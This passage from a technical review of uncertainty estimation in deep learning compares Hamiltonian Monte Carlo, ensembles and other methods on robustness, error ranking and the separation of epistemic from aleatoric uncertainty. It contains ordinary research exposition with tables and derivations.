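| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 77.0 | 91.5 | 79.3 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 78.0 |
| Cyclical sampler | 89.6 | 76.4 | 92.7 | 80.9 |
| Variational | 86.5 | 75.4 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Single network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 85.5 | 72.0 |

On clean test images, HMC was more accurate than the ensemble and gave the true labels a higher likelihood. The same was true on CIFAR-100 and the film reviews. All these networks trained on about 41,000 images without the usual random crops and flips, which partly explains why their accuracy is lower than in most CIFAR-10 studies.

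On corrupted images, the ensemble was six points more accurate than HMC. The cyclical sampler agreed with HMC more often than SGLD did, but was less accurate than SGLD on these images. Approximating the posterior more closely therefore did not reliably improve the predictions.

The agreement figures also limit how much the errors of HMC and the ensemble can differ. The two give different labels to 8.5 percent of clean images, which must include every image that only one of them classifies correctly. Their error rates are about 10.4 and 11.5 percent, so both must be wrong on at least (10.4 + 11.5 − 8.5)/2 = 6.7 percent of images. These shared errors make up at least nearly two thirds of HMC's errors and more than half of the ensemble's, though HMC could still give them lower confidence.

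Izmailov and colleagues also tested detection of unfamiliar images, with the MSP of the averaged prediction as the score for HMC.

| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| House numbers | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

HMC's AUROC is negligibly higher than the ensemble's on CIFAR-100 and modestly higher on house numbers. The Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't require a posterior, beats both methods. The test also doesn't show whether mutual information works better when computed from a near-exact posterior.

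### Dead pixels

The poor accuracy on corrupted images surprised many researchers, because robustness to such corruption was one of the main reasons to use Bayesian networks. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced much of the problem to weights that the training data do not constrain.

In the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, some pixels near the border are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. The network multiplies the first-layer weights for these dead pixels by zero, so no value of those weights fits the data better than any other. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for these weights is the same as the prior, so each HMC sample contains random values for them. Ordinary training pushes them towards zero instead, because it penalises large weights and the training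 data have no effect on these ones.

The difference appears when something brightens the border. Suppose noise raises 100 dead pixels to 0.5 and the prior has a standard deviation of 0.3. In each HMC sample, these pixels add a random amount, with a standard deviation of $0.3 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 1.5$, to the input of every first-layer unit, whereas with ordinary training they add almost nothing.

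Averaging over many samples would cancel these random amounts in a linear network, but not in a ReLU unit, which sets negative inputs to zero. A unit whose input would have been 0 without them outputs about 0.6 on average.

Pixels need not be black for this to happen. If two neighbouring pixels always have equal values in training, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference:

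$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2)(x_1+x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1-w_2)(x_1-x_2).$$

The last term is zero throughout training, so $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its prior distribution. When noise later makes the pixels unequal, the network multiplies their difference by a random weight. Izmailov and colleagues prove the same for any fixed linear relation between the inputs, and for convolutional networks when such a relation holds within the small patches the filters scan.

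The results fit this explanation. Noise breaks such relations between pixels, and it was among the corruptions that hurt the HMC networks most. These networks did comparatively well on rotated, shifted and rescaled digits, where the relations are more likely to survive. In a direct test on MNIST, adding noise along directions in which the training images hardly vary hurt the HMC network but not an ordinary one.

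Image corruption can reduce HMC's accuracy much more than an ordinary network's. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, HMC was 44 percent accurate and an ordinary network 69 percent, even though HMC was more than five percentage points more accurate on clean images.

Deep ensembles mostly avoid the problem because every member comes from ordinary training. Dropout and SWAG also stay close to ordinary training. Part of these methods' robustness therefore comes from departing from the exact posterior, which casts some doubt on the view that approximating it better would fix their faults.

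Failure detection depends on how uncertain HMC is about its errors as well as on how many it makes. The training data contain no information about what a bright border pixel means, so the posterior for its weight should be wide. Samples with different weights could then disagree about the corrupted image and trigger a warning. Accuracy doesn't measure how often that happens. But HMC also had poor log-likelihood on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so any drop in confidence did not make up for the additional errors. Even a detector that caught every HMC error would have to reject many images that an ordinary network classifies correctly.

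### Changing the prior

The authors' remedy keeps the Bayesian average but changes the prior. For the first layer, Izmailov and colleagues replace the usual Gaussian, which has the same variance in every direction, with one whose covariance follows the training inputs:

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The prior is wide in directions where the inputs vary a lot, and a dead pixel gets a variance of only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the standard deviation of the random contribution in the example above falls from 1.5 to 0.05. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

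The new prior made HMC competitive with deep ensembles in many of the tests, including those on digits and photographs from other collections. But a convolutional network on MNIST gained little without a second prior that limits the sum of the weights, and HMC still did worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. The new prior also covers only the first layer, while similar problems can arise deeper in the network, for example at units that output zero for every training image.

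A weight can follow its prior without doing any harm. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, study networks with more units than the task needs. Their simplest example has one input, $M$ hidden units and no nonlinearity:

$$f(x) = x \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{1,m}\,w_{2,m}.$$

The data determine only the sum, $\beta$. As $M$ grows, the posterior variance of each weight approaches its prior variance, and the covariance between the two weights of a unit shrinks to $\beta/M$. The weights compensate for one another as they vary, so the prediction hardly changes. The dead-pixel weights are harmful because a changed input makes the prediction depend on a combination of weights that the data never determined.

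The choice of prior seems to matter less on familiar data. Izmailov and colleagues found good accuracy across a wide range of prior variances, and three different shapes of prior gave accuracies between 86.3 and 86.9 percent on the film reviews. These results may not hold for unfamiliar inputs, where the prior matters much more.

### An exact posterior under the wrong model

With dead pixels, the posterior stays too wide in directions that later matter. Under misspecification, it can also become too narrow around a bad answer. Bayesian inference compares only the models it is given, so if none of them is right, more data concentrate the posterior on the least bad one.

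Suppose half of all lesions of a certain appearance are malignant, but the family contains only two models, which put the probability at 0.2 and 0.9. After 100 such lesions, 50 of them malignant, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

$$\left(\frac{0.2}{0.9}\right)^{50}\left(\frac{0.8}{0.1}\right)^{50} \approx 3 \times 10^{12}.$$

If the two models had equal prior probability, the posterior odds are three trillion to one in favour of the first. That model predicts "benign" with 80 percent confidence and is wrong half the time. Mutual information is almost zero because nearly all the posterior probability is on one model. The calculation is exact, so a better sampler would give the same answer.

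Large neural networks can represent far more than two probabilities, but they can still be misspecified. The likelihood may assume that labels are independent when one annotator repeated the same mistake, or that lesions at a new hospital follow the same pattern as those in the training set.

### Cold posteriors

If the exact posterior were the right target, deliberately distorting it should not help. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that it did. They sampled from

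$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

and found that a temperature $T$ below 1, which gives a "cold" posterior, predicted much better than the true posterior at $T = 1$. For a Gaussian posterior, $T = 0.01$ shrinks every standard deviation to a tenth. At $T = 1$, their Bayesian networks did worse than a single ordinary network.

Izmailov and colleagues dispute that conclusion. Their HMC networks beat deep ensembles at $T = 1$, and on the film reviews no other temperature gave better accuracy or likelihood. When they reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues without data augmentation, the cold posterior effect disappeared. With augmentation, the network trains on many altered copies of each image. The likelihood doesn't properly account for these copies, so a sharper posterior may be a reasonable correction.

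Augmentation may not be the only cause of the cold-posterior effect. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification* (Mohan and Scaife, 2024) found no such effect with HMC, but its variational networks needed a low temperature with or without augmentation. A poor approximation is a more likely cause there than the posterior itself. The paper also cites work by Noci and colleagues that found augmentation sufficient but not necessary to produce the effect.

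In the follow-up study, Izmailov and colleagues found that lowering the temperature to $T = 0.01$ gave little overall improvement on corrupted images, even though it also shrinks the random weights on dead pixels. It helped with some kinds of noise but hurt performance on other corruptions. A user who tunes $T$ for better predictions is also choosing the width of the posterior by hand, much as dropout users choose a dropout rate.

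### Cheaper samplers that start from an ensemble

Recent methods try to get some of HMC's benefits with a more practical amount of computation. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) introduces MILE, which trains a deep ensemble and then starts a sampler from each member, so the sampler doesn't need a long search for good weights. The sampler simulates a particle that moves at constant speed, and the gradient changes only its direction. MILE omits HMC's acceptance test and keeps the bias small by controlling the step size. Each chain takes 60,000 steps, which require 120,000 gradients, while an established variant of HMC needed about nine times as many gradients.

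On six small regression datasets, MILE gave the observed values a higher likelihood than the ensemble it started from did. The paper describes the total running time as roughly twice the ensemble's, but the timings it reports range from about two to five times. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, accuracy rose from 86.3 to 88.5 percent for a network with 7,452 weights and from 91.8 to 92.5 percent for one with 61,706. These networks are tiny by current standards, and each MILE step still needs the whole training set.

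Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, adapt the sampler to small batches. Batch noise can keep the particle exploring, but it is stronger for some weights than for others, which biases the samples. Their method, pSMILE, rescales the weights to even out the noise and rejects steps with unusually large energy errors. They ran it on networks with up to 22 million weights. They acknowledge that some bias remains and that a high likelihood does not prove the posterior is faithful.

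In *The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (2026), Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling is the future of Bayesian deep learning, and that progress now depends more on robust, accessible workflows than on small improvements to the algorithms.

### Evidence on error ranking

Few studies directly measure how well a near-exact posterior ranks errors. The two HMC studies by Izmailov and colleagues mainly compare accuracy, likelihood, calibration and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, so their evidence on error ranking is indirect. The pSMILE experiments are more direct because they report AURC for several approximate samplers and a deep ensemble. Cattelan and Silva's formula converts the reported accuracy and AURC into the normalised values below, where 0 is an ideal ordering and 1 a random one. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

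| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | AURC | Normalised | Imagenette accuracy (%) | AURC | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 89.95 | 0.0161 | 0.11 | 76.88 | 0.0645 | 0.18 |
| pSMILE | 91.35 | 0.0113 | 0.09 | 77.32 | 0.0589 | 0.16 |
| Cyclical sampler | 91.40 | 0.0111 | 0.09 | 76.38 | 0.0691 | 0.19 |
| Sampler with momentum | 91.04 | 0.0127 | 0.10 | 75.78 | 0.0758 | 0.21 |

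On CIFAR-10 all three samplers beat the ensemble. Judging by the normalised figures, they seem to have ranked errors slightly better as well as making fewer of them. On Imagenette only pSMILE beat the ensemble. It is somewhat unclear which metric was used, because Sommer and colleagues expand AURC as "Area Under the Reliability Curve" and describe it as a measure of calibration, but the values are about the size expected from a risk-coverage curve. Nobody measured how closely each sampler followed the posterior in this comparison, so the gains could also come from the extra computation or from averaging more networks.

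*SDE-Net* (2020) does report failure AUROC on handwritten digits. The softmax score of a single network reached 94.3, dropout 95.8, a small-batch sampler related to SGLD 96.4 and a deep ensemble 97.5. The sampler's result had a standard deviation of 1.7 across five runs, so its order relative to dropout and the ensemble could easily be due to chance.

Mohan and Scaife applied HMC itself to a small scientific dataset of radio galaxies, with 584 training images. HMC misclassified 4.2 percent of the test galaxies, and an ensemble of ten misclassified 7.7 percent. A variational approximation did about as well as HMC, misclassifying 3.9 percent, and took 40 minutes on one graphics processor, while HMC took 170 hours on two. The test set contained only 104 galaxies, so HMC made about four errors, far too few to measure how well its uncertainty ranks errors above correct predictions.

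A better test may not need another large HMC run, because Izmailov and colleagues promised to release their samples. HMC's error rate on CIFAR-10 implies about 1,000 mistakes on the standard 10,000-image test set. With the samples' predictions, one could compare how well MSP and mutual information detect those mistakes.

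## Whether the estimators separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty

Even scores computed from exact posterior samples might not separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input. On real images, most methods produce epistemic and aleatoric estimates that are correlated. Part of that correlation is real, because ambiguous inputs often also have high epistemic uncertainty. But in controlled experiments, most methods also mix the two to some degree, and their epistemic scores largely leave out the predictor's bias.

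### What separation requires

Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty matters when they call for different responses. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that is unsure about a photograph. If the object is in plain view but unfamiliar, a human or a better model may recognise it. If something hides the object, a human can't identify it either, and the remedy is to take another picture.

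Under one definition, estimates separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty if each is consistent and orthogonal. A consistent estimate rises with the kind of uncertainty it is supposed to measure, and an orthogonal one doesn't respond to the other kind, beyond any correlation between the two in the data. Consistency alone is not enough. Predictive entropy, for example, rises with both ambiguity and lack of knowledge, so it would pass as a consistent estimate of either kind.

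A simpler check is to correlate the epistemic and aleatoric estimates over a set of test images. A correlation near 1 means that they rank the images almost identically, so the second adds little. The method may be mixing the two kinds of uncertainty, but the data can also produce this result. If blurred lesions are both ambiguous and rare in the training set, even two perfect estimates would be strongly correlated. A low correlation doesn't prove that the method separates them either, since two sets of random numbers would also be nearly uncorrelated.

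### Nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented nineteen methods, including ensembles, dropout, Laplace, SWAG, evidential networks and distance scores. They tested eighteen of them on ImageNet, because one distance method was too unstable to run there. They trained each one from a pretrained ResNet-50 for 50 epochs, with five random seeds.

Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, so the entropy of their predictions can be split into expected entropy and mutual information. The rank correlation between these two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Splitting the expected loss instead of the entropy gave similar results.

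Mucsányi and colleagues also tested the scores on practical tasks. For methods that produce a second-order distribution, they tried fourteen ways of summarising it and reported the best.

| Task on ImageNet | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell corrupted images from clean ones | AUROC | Mahalanobis distance best, DDU worst at 0.675 |
| Match disagreement between human labellers | Rank correlation | Nearly all between 0.37 and 0.46 |
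| Rank errors above correct predictions | Failure AUROC | Most within 0.014 of a plain network |
| Abstain on doubtful images | Accuracy averaged over coverage | All above 0.91 except Mahalanobis distance |

The third row is the most relevant to failure detection. Most methods gained almost nothing over a single ordinary network, even with their best summary. The two evidential methods ranked errors considerably better but classified less accurately. Their ranking advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues compared methods at similar accuracy, so it was weak evidence that the evidential score itself is better.

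The Mahalanobis distance had an advantage in the first row because it was the only method trained on examples of the corrupted images, at the same strength as in the test. Its lead vanished at the next strength. For the other methods, the best summary often did not measure disagreement, although theory recommends disagreement for this task. The shallow ensemble, for example, did well with its best summary, but when scored by the epistemic part of the entropy split, it did only as well as a plain network.

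The methods' rankings on CIFAR-10 did not reliably predict their rankings on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.5 or lower on nine of the thirteen tasks. Corruption lowered both accuracy and failure AUROC on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet failure AUROC stayed almost constant while accuracy fell below 25 percent. Much of the evidence about ensembles, dropout and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes from CIFAR-10, so it may not apply to larger problems.

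### Are the true quantities correlated too?

In their reply, de Jong and colleagues prove that if the true uncertainties are correlated, valid estimates of them must be correlated too. They argue that a high correlation on a dataset such as ImageNet can be a sign of a good model.

Mucsányi and colleagues anticipated part of this argument. They note that ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images, so networks also know less about them. To estimate how much correlation this makes unavoidable, they correlated each method's epistemic estimate with disagreement between human labellers and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between a plain network's score and the Mahalanobis distance.

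Neither figure is conclusive. The 0.45 uses the methods' own epistemic estimates instead of the true values, and errors in those estimates or in the human labels could lower it. The 0.15 shows that two scores can differ, but the Mahalanobis distance was trained to detect one family of corruptions, which is narrower than measuring a lack of knowledge. Still, the gap between 0.45 and 0.78 is large enough to suggest that the entropy split itself adds correlation.

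A stronger test changes one kind of uncertainty at a time. De Jong and colleagues retrained networks on between 1 and 100 percent of the training data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. They then shuffled between 0 and 100 percent of the labels, which should mainly change aleatoric uncertainty. In each experiment, the fall in accuracy stands in for the rise in true uncertainty. If $u_a$ and $u_e$ are the estimates and $U_a$ and $U_e$ the true values, their error measure is

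$$\tfrac{1}{4}\Big(|\rho(u_a,U_a)-1| + |\rho(u_e,U_e)-1| + |\rho(u_a,U_e)| + |\rho(u_e,U_a)|\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. Perfect separation gives 0. A method that reported total uncertainty under both names would get about 0.5, because the first two terms would be near 0 and the last two near 1.

Averaged over four small datasets, the entropy split gave errors of 0.434 for deep ensembles and 0.460 for dropout, not far below that 0.5. The best method, a variational network called Flipout, got 0.363. On ImageNet, an ensemble trained from scratch did better, with an error of 0.248. Its mutual information, the epistemic estimate, followed the size of the training set closely and had a correlation of only 0.015 with label noise, as it should. Nearly all of the error came from expected entropy, the aleatoric estimate, which should not depend on training set size but had a correlation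 of 0.947 with its effect.

Pretraining raised the error from 0.332 for networks trained from scratch to 0.545 for three networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 from the same pretrained weights. Mucsányi and colleagues also used pretrained networks on ImageNet, which may explain some of the high correlations they found there. Pretraining can't explain all of them, because the correlations were even higher on CIFAR-10, where they trained their networks from scratch.

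De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that their test uses averages over a whole dataset. An epistemic estimate could have the right average at every training set size and still rank individual images badly, and a failure detector depends on that ranking.

### A benchmark with known uncertainty

Judging an uncertainty estimate for each input requires knowing that input's true uncertainty. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) made this possible for regression in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but replaced the targets with values from a random function plus noise. Because they chose the distribution of functions and the noise, they could work out which functions remained plausible after a given training sample. Combining the 13 datasets with three families of functions, four kinds of noise and two ways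 of covering the input space gave 312 tasks, each repeated with ten seeds.

Their definition of epistemic uncertainty includes the predictor's own mistakes. Let $f$ be a function that remains plausible given the data, $m(x)$ the average of all such functions at input $x$, and $a(x)$ the value that the trained model predicts. Leaving out the noise, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}_f\big[(f(x)-a(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_f\big[(f(x)-m(x))^2\big]}_{\text{spread of plausible functions}} + \underbrace{\big(m(x)-a(x)\big)^2}_{\text{predictor's bias}}.$$

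To derive this, write $f-a$ as $(f-m)+(m-a)$ and square it. The cross term disappears because $f-m$ averages to zero.

Suppose the plausible values at some input have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, but the model predicts 13. The variance is 1 and the squared bias is 9, so the epistemic uncertainty is 10. A method that estimated the variance perfectly would give only 1. An ensemble whose members all predicted about 13 would give an estimate close to 0.

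The bias term is zero if the model uses the right prior, performs exact inference and predicts the posterior mean. Otherwise it is hard to estimate, because a model able to compute $m(x)$ could predict that value, which would make the bias zero.

Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods, including neural networks, tree ensembles and Gaussian processes. The methods' average rank correlation with true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and with true aleatoric uncertainty from 0.42 to 0.86. The best two methods both use Gaussian processes, and one is a version of SNGP. The worst two were an evidential network and a network trained to predict its own loss. The evidential network's poor result is unsurprising, because training labels don't determine the spread of its distribution.

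All 17 methods followed the spread of plausible functions more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty, so they largely missed the bias. Their scores agreed only weakly with the squared distance between the prediction and the function that generated the data, which is what matters most to an operator who wants to catch bad predictions. No score could rank that distance perfectly, because the data don't determine which plausible function is the true one.

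The benchmark also helps show how much of the correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates is real. The true noise and the true spread of plausible functions had an average correlation of 0.42. The table shows the correlation between each method's two estimates and how far it exceeds the true correlation under each of the two definitions of epistemic uncertainty.

| Method | Correlation of estimates | Excess, spread only | Excess, spread and bias |
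|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.40 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| SNGP | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| SWAG | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.34 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |

If epistemic uncertainty is defined as spread alone, the ensemble and the Laplace approximation show no excess correlation, which supports the reply by de Jong and colleagues. If the definition also includes bias, the estimates from every method in the table are too strongly correlated. The methods with the least excess correlation were not the ones that best matched the true uncertainties.

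Spectral normalisation, a training constraint that keeps features spread out, raised the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty by about 0.10 for four methods that compute uncertainty from a single network's features. It made no difference for ensembles or dropout, which use disagreement between predictions.

Wizgall and colleagues also checked whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a fair substitute for measuring epistemic uncertainty directly. They trained models on white wines and measured how well the epistemic scores separated red wines from new white ones. The methods ranked in nearly the same order as in the main benchmark, but the task was easy. Red wines differ so much from white ones in their chemical measurements that the Mahalanobis distance alone reached an AUROC of 0.98. The ranking also depends on which unfamiliar inputs are tested. When they compared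 only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the deep ensemble came first with an AUROC of 0.67, and the benchmark's two best methods dropped to 0.53 and 0.55.

These results all come from regression on tabular data with fairly small models. Methods also did somewhat better when the data came from a family of functions similar to the one they use, but the best and worst methods stayed the same.

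On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about bias. For most of their methods, the scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with it. They measured bias as the log-loss distance between the human label distribution and the averaged prediction. When all labellers agree, that distance is the ordinary log loss. For a correct prediction, this is the negative log of the MSP, which is 0.01 bits at a confidence of 0.99 and 0.74 bits at 0.6. Any reasonable confidence score will therefore follow the bias on the images that the network gets right, which are the large majority. This relationship fails on confident errors. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.01, the bias is 6.6 bits, but the confidence score may still be high. A score can thus correlate highly with bias overall and still miss it on silent failures.

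### The objection to mutual information

Mutual information may be the wrong summary of a second-order distribution, even a perfect one. Wimmer and colleagues list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and show that mutual information lacks several of them. One is that complete ignorance should get the highest value. For two classes, they represent ignorance by a uniform distribution, in which every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible.

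| Second-order distribution | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row describes someone who knows that the outcome is fixed but not which way it will go. That person knows more than the person in the first row, yet mutual information is more than three times as high in the second row. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

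Another objection to mutual information is that it changes when a distribution moves without changing its width. For instance, it is 0.010 bits if the probability is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.031 bits if the probability is uniform between 0.8 and 1.

Mutual information can be defended here because it equals the expected regret under log loss. If every probability is equally plausible, a forecaster who says 0.5 has an average log loss only 0.28 bits higher than one who knows the true probability. This low value correctly measures how much the forecaster's ignorance adds to log loss, but it understates the ignorance itself.

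The objection to adding the two parts is harder to answer. Before seeing any data, a learner should have maximum total uncertainty and maximum epistemic uncertainty, both 1 bit. Since the parts must add up to the total, aleatoric uncertainty must then be zero, even for a fair coin, whose true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit. The aleatoric estimate is expected entropy, an average over the learner's current beliefs, so it is poor when those beliefs are poor.

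The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can depend on the estimator. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on shapes closer and closer to a square. The resulting increase in uncertainty was mostly aleatoric according to an ensemble and mostly epistemic according to a Laplace approximation. Both results are defensible, since a square is ambiguous between the two classes and the training set contained nothing like one. But an operator who used the split to choose between asking an expert and taking a new picture would choose differently depending on the method.

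The split also depends on training settings that developers choose for other reasons. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, point out that batch size, learning rate and regularisation all affect how much ensemble members disagree. Too much regularisation usually makes the aleatoric part too large and the epistemic part too small, and a single temperature can't correct both. Their method uses two constants:

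$$g_m = \bar f + c_2\,(f_m - \bar f), \qquad \bar p = \text{average over all members of } \text{softmax}(g_m / c_1),$$

where $f_m$ holds the logits of member $m$ and $\bar f$ is their average. The constant $c_1$ acts as a temperature and $c_2$ stretches the disagreement. If two members have logits of 3 and 1 for a class, $c_2 = 2$ turns them into 4 and 0. Fitting both constants on labelled data lowered log loss by up to 15 percent on text classification compared with existing calibration methods. The fit only rewards a better averaged prediction, however, so it doesn't guarantee that either part is correct on its own.

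Researchers have responded to the objections by proposing other measures. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) measures uncertainty separately for each class, and its variance version equals the disagreement term that Abe and colleagues used for ensembles. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computed several such measures from the same sets of predictions, some treating the predictions as a distribution and others using only the range of probabilities for each class. Neither approach was better for every measure. The differences were clearer in detecting unfamiliar inputs than in selective prediction, so replacing mutual information with a better-behaved measure may do little for error detection.

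### Medical image segmentation

In segmentation, a network labels every pixel, for example to outline a tumour. Doctors often outline the same tumour differently, which gives researchers a direct measure of ambiguity. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) paired four ways of modelling ambiguity with up to five ways of handling epistemic uncertainty, and tested the 19 resulting combinations on lung nodules, throat tumours and photographs of the retina.

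If the parts were separate, the epistemic score should be best at detecting unfamiliar images and the aleatoric score best at matching disagreement between doctors. Christensen and colleagues compare the performance $U_c$ of the score that theory recommends with the performance $U_i$ of the alternative:

$$\Delta = \frac{\arctan(U_c/U_i) - \pi/4}{\pi/4}.$$

They reverse the sign for measures where lower is better. The value is 0 if both scores do equally well and about 0.08 if the recommended score has an AUROC of 0.8 and the other 0.7. They acknowledge that the value is only indirect evidence of separation, because it also depends on the task and the size of the model.

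The recommended score won for most combinations. An earlier segmentation study, ValUES, had often found the reverse on real data, but it had used methods for ambiguity separately from methods for epistemic uncertainty. In the newer study, deep ensembles of ordinary softmax networks had the best overall results in both performance and $\Delta$.

The epistemic and aleatoric estimates still showed signs of mixing. For methods other than ensembles, the choice of ambiguity model affected how well the epistemic score detected unfamiliar images, especially for lung nodules. In every combination with an explicit epistemic method, the epistemic part averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric part, so total uncertainty was almost the same as aleatoric uncertainty. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant before adding it didn't help.

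These tests covered unfamiliar images, ambiguity and calibration, not whether misclassified pixels get higher uncertainty scores than correct ones. They support ensembles as a practical choice for segmentation, but they don't show that disagreement among ensemble members detects errors better than softmax confidence.

### Does the epistemic estimate shrink with more data?

By definition, more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. In simple models whose data determine every weight, the posterior variance falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained large image classifiers on growing subsets of CIFAR-10 and other datasets and averaged the uncertainty over a fixed test set.

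With dropout, deep ensembles and sampling methods, mutual information mostly fell with the amount of data $N$ as a power law, $N^{\gamma}$ with $\gamma$ negative. If $\gamma = -0.5$, for example, four times as much data halves the estimate. Dropout's estimates fell even at a fixed dropout rate, so these classifiers differ from a very simple network, in which dropout's spread does not depend on the amount of data.

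Estimates of epistemic uncertainty did not always fall as the training data grew. When Rosso and colleagues combined dropout with a training method that seeks flat regions of the loss, mutual information rose with more training data. When they used a Laplace approximation over the fine-tuning weights of Phi-2, a pretrained language model, the estimates stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they used. They suggest that the fine-tuning set was too small relative to the pretraining set to make a difference.

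The aleatoric estimates often fell as well, although the test images were no less ambiguous. Wimmer and colleagues saw the same in three of four experiments. But in de Jong and colleagues' experiments, aleatoric estimates usually rose with more data. Training length may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues made more passes through the smaller datasets, and a network that has memorised a few examples tends to be overconfident.

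An epistemic estimate that falls as training data are added is weak evidence that the estimator separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so if more data make a network confident enough to lower its predictive entropy to 0.1 bits, mutual information can be at most 0.1 bits, whether or not the confidence is justified.

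## Which kind of uncertainty error detection needs

Error detection needs total uncertainty, because even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty alone would miss many errors. On an ambiguous image, a network can have no epistemic uncertainty and still be wrong half the time. A separate epistemic score is more useful for deciding what to do about a doubtful prediction.

This conflicts with a common description of epistemic uncertainty. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, for example, introduces it as the quantity that "signals when predictions should not be trusted".

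### An ambiguous image and an unfamiliar one

Paplhám and colleagues compare two photographs. One is so ambiguous that cat and dog are equally likely, and the classifier gives each a probability of 0.5. The other clearly shows a cat, but the classifier has learned too little about such images and gives "cat" only 0.55. The table adds a variant of the second case, in which the classifier gives "cat" 0.45 and so labels the photograph a dog. Losses are in bits.

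| Image | True probability of cat | Predicted probability | Chance of error | Expected log loss | Aleatoric part | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, well known | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clear, unfamiliar | 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Clear, unfamiliar, mislabelled | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.15 | 0 | 1.15 |

The regret, or avoidable loss, is zero for the ambiguous image because even a perfect predictor can give only the true class probabilities and cannot determine the label in advance.

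A perfect epistemic score equals the regret. It rightly ranks the mislabelled cat as the most uncertain, but it ranks the correctly labelled cat as more uncertain than the ambiguous image, even though the classifier gets the ambiguous image wrong half the time.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 images. Eighty are clear, and it mislabels 10 of them. The other 20 are ambiguous, with two equally likely labels, so it gets about 10 of those wrong too. A score that perfectly identifies avoidable errors flags the 10 mislabelled clear images but cannot rank the remaining 90 predictions, about 10 of which are wrong. Rejecting more of them at random leaves the error rate at about 11 percent. A perfect score for total uncertainty rejects the 20 ambiguous images next, so no errors remain after 30 rejections.

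### Regret depends on the loss

Let $p$ be the true class probabilities of an input, $\hat y$ the predicted class and $y^*$ the most probable class. The chance of error splits into

$$1 - p_{\hat y} = \underbrace{(1 - p_{y^*})}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{(p_{y^*} - p_{\hat y})}_{\text{regret}}.$$

If an image has a 0.9 probability of being a cat and the model predicts 0.55, the log-loss regret is 0.42 bits. The regret in error rate is zero, because the model already picks the best label. Mutual information estimates the log-loss regret, so it can be high on an input where more knowledge would not change the predicted label.

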